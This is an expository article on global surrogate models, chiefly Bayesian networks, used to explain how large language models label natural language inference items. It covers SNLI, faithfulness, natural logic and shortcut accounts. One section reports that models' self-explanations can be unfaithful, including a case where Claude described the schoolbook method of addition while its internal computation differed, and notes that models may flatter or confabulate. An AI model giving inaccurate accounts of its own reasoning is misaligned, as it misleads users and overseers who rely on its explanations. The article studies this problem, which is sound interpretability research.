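# Global surrogate models for explaining how large language models make natural language inference decisions

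## What a global surrogate is and what it is meant to explain

A global surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one across a whole task, so that people can study the simple model instead. Here the complex model is a large language model, and the task is natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A language model can label sentence pairs and write a reason for each label, but that reason may not describe how the model arrived at the label. People build surrogates mainly because of this uncertainty.

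### The task and its datasets

Each NLI item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is *entailment* if the premise makes the hypothesis true, *contradiction* if the premise rules it out, and *neutral* if neither holds. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) illustrates all three labels with one premise, the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field."

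| Hypothesis | Label | Why |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment | Dogs are animals, and a field is outdoors. |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral | The dogs may be puppies and may be after a stick, but the caption leaves both open. |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction | The dogs cannot be running and sitting at the same time. |

The examples come from the instructions given to the roughly 2,500 crowd workers who wrote the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 sentence pairs. Each worker saw a photo's caption but not the photo, and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Bowman and colleagues chose captions because the labels depend on assuming that both sentences describe the same scene. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences refer to the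 same boat.

For about a tenth of the pairs, four more people chose a label, and any label with at least three of the five votes became the gold label. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs, and about 2% had no gold label. Agreement was lowest on neutral pairs. A gold label is therefore a majority opinion, usually a well-supported one. A surrogate has to reproduce the language model's label, even when it differs from the gold label.

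*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added human-written reasons to the corpus. Workers saw a pair with its label, highlighted the words they thought essential, and then wrote a reason using some of those words. For example, one premise has an adult in black holding a stick, and the hypothesis has an adult walking away empty-handed. The worker's reason for "contradiction" was that holding a stick implies using one's hands. Many of the reasons similarly tie a phrase in one sentence to a phrase in the other. When Camburu and colleagues graded a sample of 1,000 reasons by hand, they found an error rate of about 10% overall and nearly 20% for entailment.

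In SNLI, the hypothesis alone is often enough to predict the label. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions, and Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model that never saw the premise still got 67% of the labels right. Reasons are much harder to guess from the hypothesis alone. Given only the hypothesis, one of their networks got 66 of the first 100 test labels right, while another, trained to write reasons, produced about 7 correct reasons. A correct label is therefore weak evidence that a model compared the hypothesis with the premise.

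### Plausible reasons and faithful ones

One SNLI premise describes a man inspecting the uniform of a figure in an East Asian country, and its hypothesis is "The man is sleeping." Suppose a language model labels the pair a contradiction and adds that nobody can inspect a uniform while asleep. The reason is true, it supports the label, and most readers would accept it, but it would look the same if the model had picked "contradiction" simply because "sleeping" so often goes with that label. In that case, the model would have given the same label for almost any premise.

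Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to people and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's output. The remark about inspecting uniforms is plausible whether or not the model compared inspecting with sleeping, but it is faithful only if the model did.

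Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this distinction that human ratings of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, since a rater who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Gold labels cannot measure it either, because a method should be able to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Jacovi and Goldberg also prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so one can nearly always find a counterexample. Surrogates need this graded standard because they only approximate the model.

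There are several grounds for doubting a *self-explanation*, the reason a language model writes for its own label. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that the model generates the reason by the same process as the label, without access to information about how that process ran. Asking for a reason can also change the answer, so the decision being explained may not be the one the model would otherwise have made. And a model that tends to flatter its reader or make things up can produce a coherent justification for a label that had other causes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a mismatch between a model's explanation and its computation. When Anthropic's model Claude added two numbers, researchers found one internal pathway that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out the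 last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that the self-explanations of 18 models helped an observer predict the same models' answers to related questions, although 5–15% of the explanations were highly misleading. But a user has no way to tell which ones to believe. A surrogate gives an account of the decision that does not depend on the model's own description of it.

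### Local and global surrogates

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, give a general recipe for a surrogate. Call the complex model *h*. From some class of readable models, such as short decision trees, choose the model *g* that minimises

L(g, h) + λR(g).

Here L measures how much the outputs of *g* differ from those of *h*, R increases with the complexity of *g*, and λ sets how much agreement to give up for simplicity. The formula does not use gold labels, so when *h*, the *target model*, mislabels a pair, a good surrogate gives it the same wrong label. *Label agreement*, which much of the literature calls fidelity, is the share of inputs to which *g* and *h* give the same label. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) treats high fidelity as a precondition for using a surrogate, because reasoning about the simple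 model can stand in for reasoning about the complex one only if the simple model approximates it.

The best-known surrogates are local, meaning that each imitates the target model only on inputs similar to a particular one. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the standard method, LIME. To explain one decision about a text, LIME makes many copies of the text with random words deleted and records the target model's output for each copy. It then fits a weighted sum over a handful of words to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The words and their weights in the sum are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation of one post showed that the classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to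 do with either subject.

For the sleeping man, LIME might likewise show that "sleeping" had most of the influence on the prediction, but not how the target model handles other pairs. Ribeiro and colleagues note that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, because a feature that matters near one input may matter little elsewhere. A global surrogate has to match the target model across the whole task, though in practice researchers check it on a finite sample of inputs. Vidal and Ferry describe surrogates that provably match the target model everywhere, such as a single decision tree that reproduces a whole collection of trees. But finding the smallest such tree is already a hard computational problem, and nothing comparable seems realistic for a language model that reads free text.

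Global surrogates also differ in where their structure comes from. TREPAN, a method from the 1990s, extracts a decision tree from a neural network and selects the questions at the branches during fitting, so the researcher learns what the tree contains only afterwards. Alternatively, a researcher can start with an *explanatory hypothesis*, a stated guess about how the target model solves the task, and build the surrogate so that its parts correspond to the parts of the guess. The data then determine only the surrogate's numerical parameters. Braun and Kunz (2024) took this second approach for NLI in *A Hypothesis-Driven Framework for the Analysis of Self-Rationalising Models*. They guessed that the language model compares phrases from the premise with phrases from the hypothesis, labels each pair, and derives the final label from those results by fixed rules.

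A freely learned surrogate will probably reach higher label agreement, since it can exploit any pattern that helps, including the "sleeping" shortcut. For the same reason, its agreement provides little evidence about any particular account of the decision. A surrogate built on an explanatory hypothesis tests one account. If it disagrees with the target model, either the hypothesis is wrong or the researcher has implemented it badly. Building such a surrogate takes manual work. LIME runs on any classifier without being redesigned, whereas Braun and Kunz expect that a new task, language or hypothesis will often need a new design. They also describe their own hypothesis as obviously oversimplified, a starting point for later refinement. An oversimplified surrogate can still be useful. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024) likens simple surrogates to the toy models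 of the natural and social sciences, which are useful even though they are known to leave most things out.

### Bayesian networks

Braun and Kunz expressed their guess as a Bayesian network, which is a diagram with a set of probability tables. Each node stands for a variable that can take one of several values. An arrow from one node to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the value of the first, and following the arrows from a node can never lead back to it. Each node has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

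A three-node network with invented numbers is enough to show how this works. It is much cruder than anything Braun and Kunz built.

- X is the pair of main verbs, one from the premise and one from the hypothesis.
- Z records whether the two verbs clash, yes or no.
- Y records whether the label is "contradiction", yes or no.

The arrows run X → Z → Y. Suppose the verbs "inspects" and "sleeping" clash with probability 0.9. Suppose also the label is "contradiction" with probability 0.95 when they clash and 0.10 when they do not, because something else in the sentences may conflict.

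SNLI records the sentences and the label but not whether the verbs clash, which makes Z a *hidden variable*. To get the probability of the label from the verbs, one adds up the ways of reaching it through each value of Z:

P(contradiction | inspects, sleeping) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865.

For "smiling" and "laughing", with a 0.05 chance of a clash, the same sum gives about 0.14. The calculation also works in reverse. For "inspects" and "sleeping", knowing that the label is "contradiction" raises the probability that the verbs clashed from 0.9 to 0.855 / 0.865, or about 0.99. This reverse step makes it possible to fit the network without observing its middle layer.

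The arrows missing from a Bayesian network encode many of its assumptions. Here, the lack of an arrow from X to Y means that the verbs affect the label only through the clash. Formally, P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | Z), so once Z is known, learning which verbs were involved doesn't change the probability of Y. This property, called conditional independence, makes the network smaller, since with 1,000 verb pairs the table for Y needs two rows instead of 2,000. It also makes the network easier to refute, because the missing arrow would be a mistake if "sleeping" pushed the target model towards "contradiction" even when the verbs did not clash.

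Hidden variables weaken this test somewhat, because the designer chooses the name "clash" and nothing in the arithmetic makes the variable match it. Fitting could give "sleeping" a high probability of clashing with every verb, and the surrogate would then still contain the shortcut, in a node labeled "clash".

Braun and Kunz read an arrow from A to B as "A causes B". Probability theory does not require this reading, because a network can correctly describe which variables depend on which even if none of its arrows represents a cause. A surrogate's arrows describe how the surrogate produces its label, and label agreement alone does not show that anything inside the language model corresponds to them.

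### The steps of the work

Braun and Kunz's study is the central case because it goes from a written guess to a comparison of both labels and explanations. Their target model was text-davinci-003, a now-retired version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They built two surrogates, but neither closely resembled the target. They carried out the first five of the work's seven steps and discussed the sixth without settling it.

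1. State an explanatory hypothesis about how the target model chooses its labels.
2. Turn it into a network by choosing the variables, the arrows and the rules that produce the final label.
3. Fit the probabilities, including those of the hidden variables.
4. Compare the surrogate's labels with the target model's.
5. Compare the surrogate's explanations with the target model's self-explanations.
6. Where the two diverge, find out whether the explanatory hypothesis or its implementation is at fault.
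7. Where they agree, test whether the target model really decides in the way that the surrogate does.

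## Choosing an explanatory hypothesis to test

Braun and Kunz's explanatory hypothesis is that GPT-3.5 gives each pair of phrases one of the three NLI labels, called the pair's *phrase relation*, and then applies fixed *combining rules*. Roughly, the item is a contradiction if any pair is contradictory. It is an entailment if no pair is contradictory and every phrase of the hypothesis follows from some phrase of the premise. Otherwise, it is neutral.

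In one example, the premise describes two dogs running through a field. If the hypothesis is "There are animals outdoors," then "dogs" entails "animals", "field" entails "outdoors", and the label is entailment. If the hypothesis is "The pets are sitting on a couch," then "running" conflicts with "sitting", and that one pair is enough to make the label contradiction.

Braun and Kunz started from intuition about what a language model might do. Other researchers have proposed at least four simpler accounts of how models label NLI items. A surrogate's agreement with the model's labels is weak evidence for its hypothesis unless we know what these simpler accounts predict for the same items.

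### The precedent in natural logic

*Natural logic* is a way of judging inferences from the wording of sentences, without translating them into a formal language. The tradition goes back to Aristotle's syllogisms. *Modeling Semantic Containment and Exclusion in Natural Language Inference* (MacCartney and Manning, 2008) presents NatLog, a program based on natural logic.

NatLog starts from a list of edits that turn the premise into the hypothesis, each of which deletes, inserts or replaces a few words. A classifier trained on 2,449 hand-labeled edits assigns each edit one of seven relations, using only the words in the edit. *An extended model of natural logic* (MacCartney and Manning) defines the relations by analogy with sets and shows how they map onto the three NLI labels.

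| Relation | Example | NLI label |
|---|---|---|
| equivalence | couch, sofa | entailment |
| forward entailment | crow, bird | entailment |
| reverse entailment | European, French | neutral |
| negation | human, nonhuman | contradiction |
| alternation | cat, dog | contradiction |
| cover | animal, nonhuman | neutral |
| independence | hungry, hippo | neutral |

The steps so far compare phrases, as Braun and Kunz's account does, but with finer labels. In the next step, *projection*, which their account lacks, NatLog adjusts each relation according to where the edit falls in the sentence. In most places the relation stays the same. For example, "parrots" entails "birds", so "Some parrots talk" entails "Some birds talk". After "no", "not" or "without", entailment reverses, so "No fish talk" entails "No carp talk". After "most", entailment disappears, so neither "Most humans talk" nor "Most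 animals talk" entails the other.

Finally, NatLog combines the adjusted relations in order. One of MacCartney and Manning's examples pairs the premise "Jimmy Dean refused to move without blue jeans" with the hypothesis "James Dean didn't dance without pants."

- The two names are equivalent.
- Deleting "refused to" gives an alternation, since nobody both refuses to move and moves.
- Inserting "not" gives a negation. An alternation followed by a negation amounts to forward entailment: fish are not human, so they are nonhuman.
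- Replacing "move" with "dance" is a reverse entailment out of context. The edit falls under "not", so projection turns it into a forward entailment.
- Blue jeans are jeans, and jeans are pants. Both edits fall under two negative words, which cancel out, so both remain forward entailments.

The chain as a whole comes to entailment, which is correct. A bare comparison of "move" with "dance" would have suggested neutral.

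MacCartney and Manning tested NatLog, using hand-corrected edit lists, on 183 single-premise problems from FraCaS, a suite organised by type of inference. NatLog got 70.5% right, compared with 59.6% for their previous system. It solved 43 of the 44 problems about quantifiers such as "no" and "every", but only 6 of the 25 that depend on words left out of a sentence.

### Where phrase comparison is too simple

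"No dog runs" entails "No poodle runs", but the combining rules label the pair neutral because "dog" does not entail "poodle", so nothing in the premise covers "poodle". With the sentences swapped, the rules predict entailment because "poodle" entails "dog" and "runs" entails "runs", but the correct label is neutral. Better word knowledge would not fix these errors, because every phrase relation is already correct.

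One could reply that the phrases are "no dog" and "no poodle", and that the first entails the second. This works when the negative word is next to the noun, but in "Nobody in the park is walking a dog", the phrase would have to span the whole sentence. Braun and Kunz's wording leaves open what counts as a phrase, so the example refutes only some versions of their explanatory hypothesis.

Braun and Kunz's implementation also has no slot for negation. Its networks receive the subject, verb, object, location and clothing from each sentence. If "is sleeping" and "is not sleeping" both reach a network as "sleeping", it will give them the same label, however well it is fitted. An extra slot would fix this without changing the explanatory hypothesis, but handling the poodle example would require adding a step to the hypothesis, such as projection.

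SNLI contains few items that would reveal these faults. Choi (2026), in *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, used a program to search hypotheses for words that reverse or block entailment, such as "no" and "most". It found them in 551 of 9,986 SNLI hypotheses (5.5%) and in 3,329 of 10,000 (33%) from MultiNLI, a later corpus that covers more kinds of text. These figures are rough because the program ignored premises and its output differed from Choi's own judgment on about a tenth of a 200-item sample. Annotators agreed about as often on these items as on the rest, so ambiguity is a weak explanation for a surrogate's errors on them.

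Comparing words across the two sentences can still help newer models. *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez, 2026) adds relations between word pairs, taken from a database of everyday concepts called ConceptNet, to the language model's prompt. A hypothesis word that is equivalent to or more general than the premise word (dog, animal) counts in favor of entailment, and one that is more specific or different (dog, cat) counts against it. This raised accuracy by around 10% for some models, with the clearest gains on items that are not entailments. But a model that already worked out these relations reliably should gain little from having them in the prompt, so the result is weak evidence against the hypothesis that those models compare phrases unaided.

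### The rivals as graphs

Each account corresponds to a small network, like the earlier one with the clashing verbs.

| Account | Graph |
|---|---|
| Phrase comparison | premise phrase and hypothesis phrase → phrase relation, for each pair; all phrase relations → label |
| Cues in the hypothesis | words of the hypothesis → label |
| Word overlap | words of the premise and words of the hypothesis → amount of overlap → label |
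| Recall | hypothesis → whether the model takes it for a known fact → label |
| Word frequency | premise verb and hypothesis verb → which is more common → label |

In the graphs for cues and recall, no arrow leads from the premise to the label. If either account were complete, replacing the premise with any other sentence would not change the label. The overlap and frequency accounts use the premise, but only in one simple comparison with the hypothesis.

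Researchers have mostly tested overlap, recall and frequency with two labels, entailment and everything else. SNLI has three labels, so a surrogate built from one of these accounts needs an extra rule to separate contradiction from neutral, unless researchers score all the surrogates on two labels.

### Cues and overlap

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports that a classifier given only the hypothesis reaches 67% accuracy on SNLI, while always choosing the most common label would give 34%. Each label has telltale wording. Contradictions use words such as "cat", entailed hypotheses use generic words such as "outdoors" and "animal", and neutral ones add a modifier or a purpose. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions to annotators encouraged some of these habits, since the sample hypotheses about two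 dogs include the phrases "animals outdoors" and "to catch a stick".

Models trained on SNLI learned these patterns. Three of the best systems of the time scored 92–93% on the SNLI items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 69–73% on those it got wrong. A language model that sees only a few examples in its prompt has had less opportunity to learn these patterns, unless SNLI was in its training text.

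Natural language inference data still contain cues that help a model guess the label from the hypothesis sentence alone. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model had an average confidence of 0.84 for contradictions, 0.62 for neutral items and 0.58 for entailments. A surrogate built on these cues should therefore do best on contradictions.

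Language models also produce such cues when they write hypotheses. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral. Classifiers that saw only the hypotheses labelled 86–96% of the resulting items correctly, compared with 72% of human-written ones. GPT-4 alone used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. These results concern how models write hypotheses rather than how they label items, but they suggest that model-written items are poorly suited to comparing surrogates, because a cue surrogate would agree with almost any competent model on them.

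Braun and Kunz state that their network by design cannot pick up these cues. That is true of sentence length and probably of negation words, but not of "sleeping", "cat" or "outdoors", which can enter the network as a verb, a subject and a location. Fitting could then hide a cue inside a phrase relation, as in the earlier example of clashing verbs.

Under the overlap account, a model assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of the premise's own words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found 2,158 MultiNLI training items that support this rule and only 261 that contradict it. They generated HANS, 30,000 sentence pairs, half of which break the rule or one of two narrower versions of it. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor." Four models trained on MultiNLI mostly got less than 10% of the rule-breaking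 items right, where guessing would give 50%. Even BERT, then among the best models, scored 0% when the subject and object were swapped.

Those models are now old. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports a milder pattern in newer models, whose accuracy on sentence pairs involving metaphors tended to be lower when the sentences were longer and shared less wording. This fits the overlap account, but such pairs may just be harder.

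HANS is also a difficult test for phrase comparison. With "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", every phrase of the hypothesis has an identical phrase in the premise. The network's rules therefore give entailment, the same wrong answer that overlap gives, unless the network treats "judge" and "lawyer" as contradictory subjects. Braun and Kunz suggest HANS for future work, but pairs with little overlap would better distinguish phrase comparison from overlap.

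### Recall of known facts

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested text-davinci-003, the same model that Braun and Kunz studied. They first asked it whether each hypothesis was true, false or unknown, without giving a premise. They then replaced each premise's verb phrase with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", while the hypothesis remained "George Bush is a politician from Texas." The new premise seldom entails the hypothesis, yet the model was 2.2 times as likely to answer "entailment" when it had called the hypothesis true.

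Names seem to trigger the recall. The model correctly labelled 92.3% of the true entailments in the original items. When McKenna and colleagues replaced the names in both sentences with other often-mentioned names of the same type, which leaves the logic unchanged, the model correctly labelled 55.3%.

They also split the original items by whether recall would lead to the gold label. They scored the model by area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well its confidence separates entailments from other items, and rescaled it so that guessing gives 0 and perfect separation gives 100. GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 where recall led to the gold label and 10.8 where it did not. A similar split by word frequency gave 53.5 and 43.2.

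These items come from Levy/Holt, a dataset of short statements about named people, places and things. SNLI's hypotheses usually describe unnamed people in photographs, so there is no fact to recall about whether "the man" is sleeping. Recall therefore probably explains little of GPT-3.5's behavior on SNLI, although it matters a great deal on Levy/Holt.

Some newer models can ignore known facts when judging whether an argument is valid. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tests 14 models on 160 syllogisms and scores each answer against both the argument's validity and its believability. Six models were more than 95% accurate on validity. The best models' answers matched believability only about as often as chance would predict, so these models apparently did not base their answers on it. However, a syllogism is plainly a logic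 exercise, and models may rely more on recall when they judge ordinary sentences.

### Word frequency

Language models learn from text in which some words and combinations are far more common than others. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) sets out a theory of how this produces shortcuts, in which a combination that was frequent in training wins over the one that the prompt supports. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, examine a specific shortcut for NLI: answering "entailment" when the hypothesis has the more common verb. They look up verb frequencies in WordFreq, a library that pools several text sources, average them within each sentence, and subtract:

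Bias(hypothesis, premise) = Freq(hypothesis) − Freq(premise).

A positive value points to entailment. The shortcut often works because general words tend to be more common than specific ones. For instance, whispering entails talking, and "talk" is the more common verb. In the dictionary database WordNet, the specific verbs had an average frequency of 4.13 and their more general counterparts 12.18 (all frequencies are multiplied by 1,000). Levy/Holt has the same pattern, with entailments averaging 9.97 for the premise and 24.29 for the hypothesis, while the other items average 8.38 and 6.53. In MultiNLI, the entailment averages are much closer, at 69.30 and 72.71.

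Cheng and colleagues divided Levy/Holt into consistent items, where the shortcut gives the gold label, and adversarial items, where it gives the wrong one. They tested four open models before and after training them on a set of logically valid but factually false entailments. The scores are AUCs without McKenna and colleagues' rescaling, so guessing gives about 50.

| Model | Consistent | Adversarial | Consistent, after training | Adversarial, after training |
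|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.25 | 70.55 | 85.25 | 69.67 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 | 61.74 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 73.51 | 64.99 | 80.8 | 62.18 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.31 | 57.23 | 83.61 | 58.79 |

Every model did worse on the adversarial items. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models use frequency as a shortcut and that training on NLI data makes them rely on it more. The second conclusion seems too strong for this training set. Training greatly improved three models on consistent items, but it changed the adversarial scores by less than three points in either direction. The results from training LLaMA-3-8B on two standard NLI datasets support the conclusion better. Its adversarial score fell to 57.49 with one dataset and 58.91 with the other, with no gain on consistent items.

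The adversarial items might simply be harder. Levy/Holt only partly addresses this problem by including each pair in both directions. Suppose A entails B, but B does not entail A. If B has the more common verb, the shortcut is right in both directions and both items are consistent. If A has the more common verb, the shortcut is wrong in both directions and both items are adversarial. Each group therefore has about as many entailments as non-entailments, so a model cannot do well on one group just by favoring "entailment".

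But the two groups contain different verb pairs. In the adversarial group, the more specific verb is also the more common one, and these pairs may involve obscure words, looser entailments or doubtful gold labels. People might also do worse on them, but Cheng and colleagues report no human scores for comparison.

Frequency cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that used only frequency would rank the adversarial items backwards and score below 50, and the lowest adversarial score is 57.23. The models have at most 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the drop may be a different size in the leading models of 2026.

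Difficulty matters less in McKenna and colleagues' test with random premises, because the right answer is nearly always the same. With names replaced by placeholders such as "location X", GPT-3.5 was 1.8 times as likely to answer "entailment" when the premise had the rarer wording. Some of this difference may reflect real entailments, since 9.6% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis. These were probably mostly premises with the rarer wording, because specific verbs tend to be rare. A cleaner experiment would replace one verb with a rarer synonym that the model knows. The frequency account predicts that this would change some labels, while difficulty alone gives little reason to expect it.

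Several hypotheses could each be partly true. McKenna and colleagues found a stronger frequency effect when they masked the names, perhaps because the model relies on frequency when it has no fact to recall. A surrogate could include arrows for both recall and frequency, but it would be harder to refute.

### Making an explanatory hypothesis testable

The hypothesis that "the model compares phrases" is too vague to test until researchers specify its variables, which are the phrases being compared and the possible relations between them. Braun and Kunz use five kinds of phrase and three relations.

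Their graph also includes independence assumptions that one can check, such as that the relation between two verbs depends only on those verbs. For the premise "A man is running past a dog" and the hypothesis "The dog is sitting," the right label is neutral, because running and sitting exclude each other only for the same subject. A network that compares the verbs without regard to their subjects must either label this pair a contradiction or miss the contradiction when the hypothesis is "The man is sitting."

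The most useful items are those where the accounts predict different labels, but on many SNLI items they agree. For example, when the premise describes an activity and the hypothesis says someone is sleeping, phrase comparison and cues both predict contradiction. The following pairs distinguish phrase comparison from each of the other accounts, assuming that the overlap rule predicts "not entailment" when overlap is low.

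| Premise | Hypothesis | Phrase comparison | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man is napping on a bench. | The man is sleeping. | entailment | cues: contradiction |
| Two dogs are running through a field. | There are animals outdoors. | entailment | overlap: not entailment |
| George Bush resided in Texas. | George Bush is a politician from Texas. | neutral | recall: entailment |
| The girl is eating an apple. | The girl is ingesting an apple. | entailment | frequency: not entailment |

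A real test would need many pairs of each kind, as well as pairs that phrase comparison gets wrong. Phrase comparison gives the correct label in all four rows, so a model that reasoned soundly in a different way would give the same answers. The pair "No dog runs" and "No poodle runs" is more informative, because a model that compared "dog" with "poodle" and applied the combining rules would wrongly label it neutral. If the target model reliably labels such pairs as entailment, it is not using that method on them.

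## Building the network and computing a label

Braun and Kunz, who presented their work at a student research workshop in March 2024, used a simple construction in which every step loses or distorts some information. A program extracts up to five phrases from each sentence, and a lookup table turns each phrase into a list of numbers. Neural networks then estimate the probability of each phrase relation, and the combining rules turn those estimates into a label.

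### Extracting the phrases

The extraction uses spaCy, an open-source text-processing library. Its dependency parser links each word to the word it depends on and names the link. In "A man inspects a uniform," it links "man" to "inspects" as the subject and "uniform" to "inspects" as the object. Braun and Kunz use these links to fill five slots for each sentence: the subject, the verb, the object, and the subject's location and clothing. They chose the slots after looking through the training data and call the list obviously incomplete.

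Anything that fits none of the slots is left out, including purposes such as "to catch a stick". Slots can be added, but each one makes the network much larger because every slot in one sentence pairs with every slot in the other. A sixth slot would raise the number of phrase relations in the large network from 25 to 36.

The program can also pick an unhelpful word. In one of Braun and Kunz's examples, the premise is "A man tries to get himself into shape on a treadmill" and the hypothesis is "A man exercising." The small network's explanation includes the claim that "get" is the same as "exercising", so the verb slot evidently contained only "get". Without "into shape", "get" is no evidence of exercise, so a person who saw only the slots would have to infer it from the treadmill.

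Braun and Kunz discard sentences with more than one subject, verb or object, which leaves 30.8% of the data, or roughly 175,000 of SNLI's 570,000 pairs. Each remaining sentence has at most one verb, so the network doesn't need a way to choose which verb to compare. The filter presumably removes hypotheses such as "Two men are smiling and laughing at the cats playing on the floor," an example from Bowman and colleagues' paper.

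The remaining pairs are not a random sample. Phrase comparison is most likely to work on sentences with one subject and one verb, because there is less room for confusion about who is doing what. Label agreement on these pairs is therefore weak evidence about the other 69.2%, which a global surrogate should also cover. If every discarded pair counted as a disagreement, label agreement could not exceed 30.8%.

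### Turning phrases into numbers

SpaCy comes with a vector of 300 numbers for each common word, computed from how people use the word in a large body of text. Braun and Kunz represent a phrase by adding up the vectors of its words. If a sentence gives several locations or items of clothing, they add up the vectors for those as well.

Adding word vectors ignores word order, so "a park near a museum" and "a museum near a park" get the same vector. It also merges details that would be easier to compare separately. "On a bench in a park" becomes a single vector, and to work out that it entails "in a park", a network has to detect that phrase's contribution to the sum. Each word also has the same vector in every sentence, so "bank" gets the same one whether it means a riverside or a lender.

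Ignoring the rest of the sentence does have one advantage, which shows up in Wu, Zhang and colleagues' *Weakly Supervised Explainable Phrasal Reasoning with Neural Fuzzy Logic* (2021). They built an NLI classifier that labels pairs of phrases and combines those labels by rules much like Braun and Kunz's. They scored its sentence labels against gold labels and its phrase labels against human annotations, using an F score from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed and spurious labels.

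| Version of the classifier | Sentence accuracy (%) | Average phrase F score |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase's own words only | 76.3 | 59.0 |
| Phrase's own words only, sentences split at random | 72.4 | 44.0 |
| Information from the whole sentence | 84.0 | 54.2 |
| Information from the whole sentence, sentences split at random | 82.8 | 43.7 |

When the classifier had whole-sentence information, it labeled more sentence pairs correctly but fewer phrases. Splitting the sentences into meaningless chunks then lowered its accuracy by only about one point. Wu and colleagues conclude that such information lets a model label a pair without comparing its phrases. Braun and Kunz's vectors prevent this shortcut, but a model can still skip the comparison by relying on cue words such as "sleeping".

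### Other ways to divide a sentence

Wu and colleagues don't use fixed slots. Their program, which also uses hand-written rules on top of spaCy, extracts prepositional phrases, then noun phrases, then verb phrases, then any remaining content words. From "The woman is showing off her blue dog at the playground," it extracts "at the playground", "the woman", "her blue dog" and "is showing off". A verb phrase can include "not", so "is not sleeping" stays distinct from "is sleeping". The program then pairs a premise phrase with a hypothesis phrase if each is the other's closest match. Learning from data begins only after this, when the classifier labels the pairs.

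Another option is to divide only the hypothesis. *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues, 2022) cuts it after each noun phrase. "A man in a wetsuit walks out of the water carrying a surfboard" becomes "a man", "in a wetsuit", "walks out of the water" and "carrying a surfboard". A neural network compares each piece with the whole premise, which mentions the man, the wetsuit and the water but no surfboard, so the label is neutral. This method keeps the premise intact, and it nearly matched an ordinary neural classifier's accuracy on SNLI. However, it identifies only which part of the hypothesis caused the label, not which part of the premise conflicts with that part.

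A language model can also rewrite the hypothesis as *atoms*, short statements that each contain one piece of information. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) did this with Llama-3-8B in *NLI under the Microscope*. In one of their examples, the premise describes a father and daughter riding a lawn mower down a street, and the hypothesis is "two men cut grass by hand". The premise contradicts two of the hypothesis's six atoms, "There are two people who are men" and "The method of cutting grass is by hand", and entails the other four. Atoms can express numbers, methods and purposes, which Braun and Kunz have no slots for.

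There is no single correct way to divide a hypothesis into atoms. In *Atomic-SNLI*, Huang (2026) applied a model trained for this task to SNLI's test set and got just one atom for 89.2% of the 9,824 hypotheses. With one atom, there is nothing to combine, so the label depends entirely on a single opaque comparison between the premise and that atom. A finer division makes more of the decision visible but requires more comparisons, each of which could be wrong.

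### The large and small networks

Slots 1 to 5 are subject, verb, object, location and clothing, in that order. The premise phrase in slot k is x₁,ₖ, and the hypothesis phrase in slot l is x₂,ₗ. The phrase relation zₖ,ₗ is a hidden variable whose value is entailment, contradiction or neutral. The network has arrows from x₁,ₖ and x₂,ₗ to zₖ,ₗ, and from zₖ,ₗ to the label Y.

The large network has all 25 phrase relations. The small network has 19. It omits the six that compare the subject, verb or object of one sentence with a different one of these three in the other sentence. Braun and Kunz expected these six to usually be neutral, because the subject of one sentence rarely entails or contradicts the object of the other.

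| Premise phrase | Hypothesis subject | Hypothesis verb | Hypothesis object | Hypothesis location | Hypothesis clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | both | large only | large only | both | both |
| Verb | large only | both | large only | both | both |
| Object | large only | large only | both | both | both |
| Location | both | both | both | both | both |
| Clothing | both | both | both | both | both |

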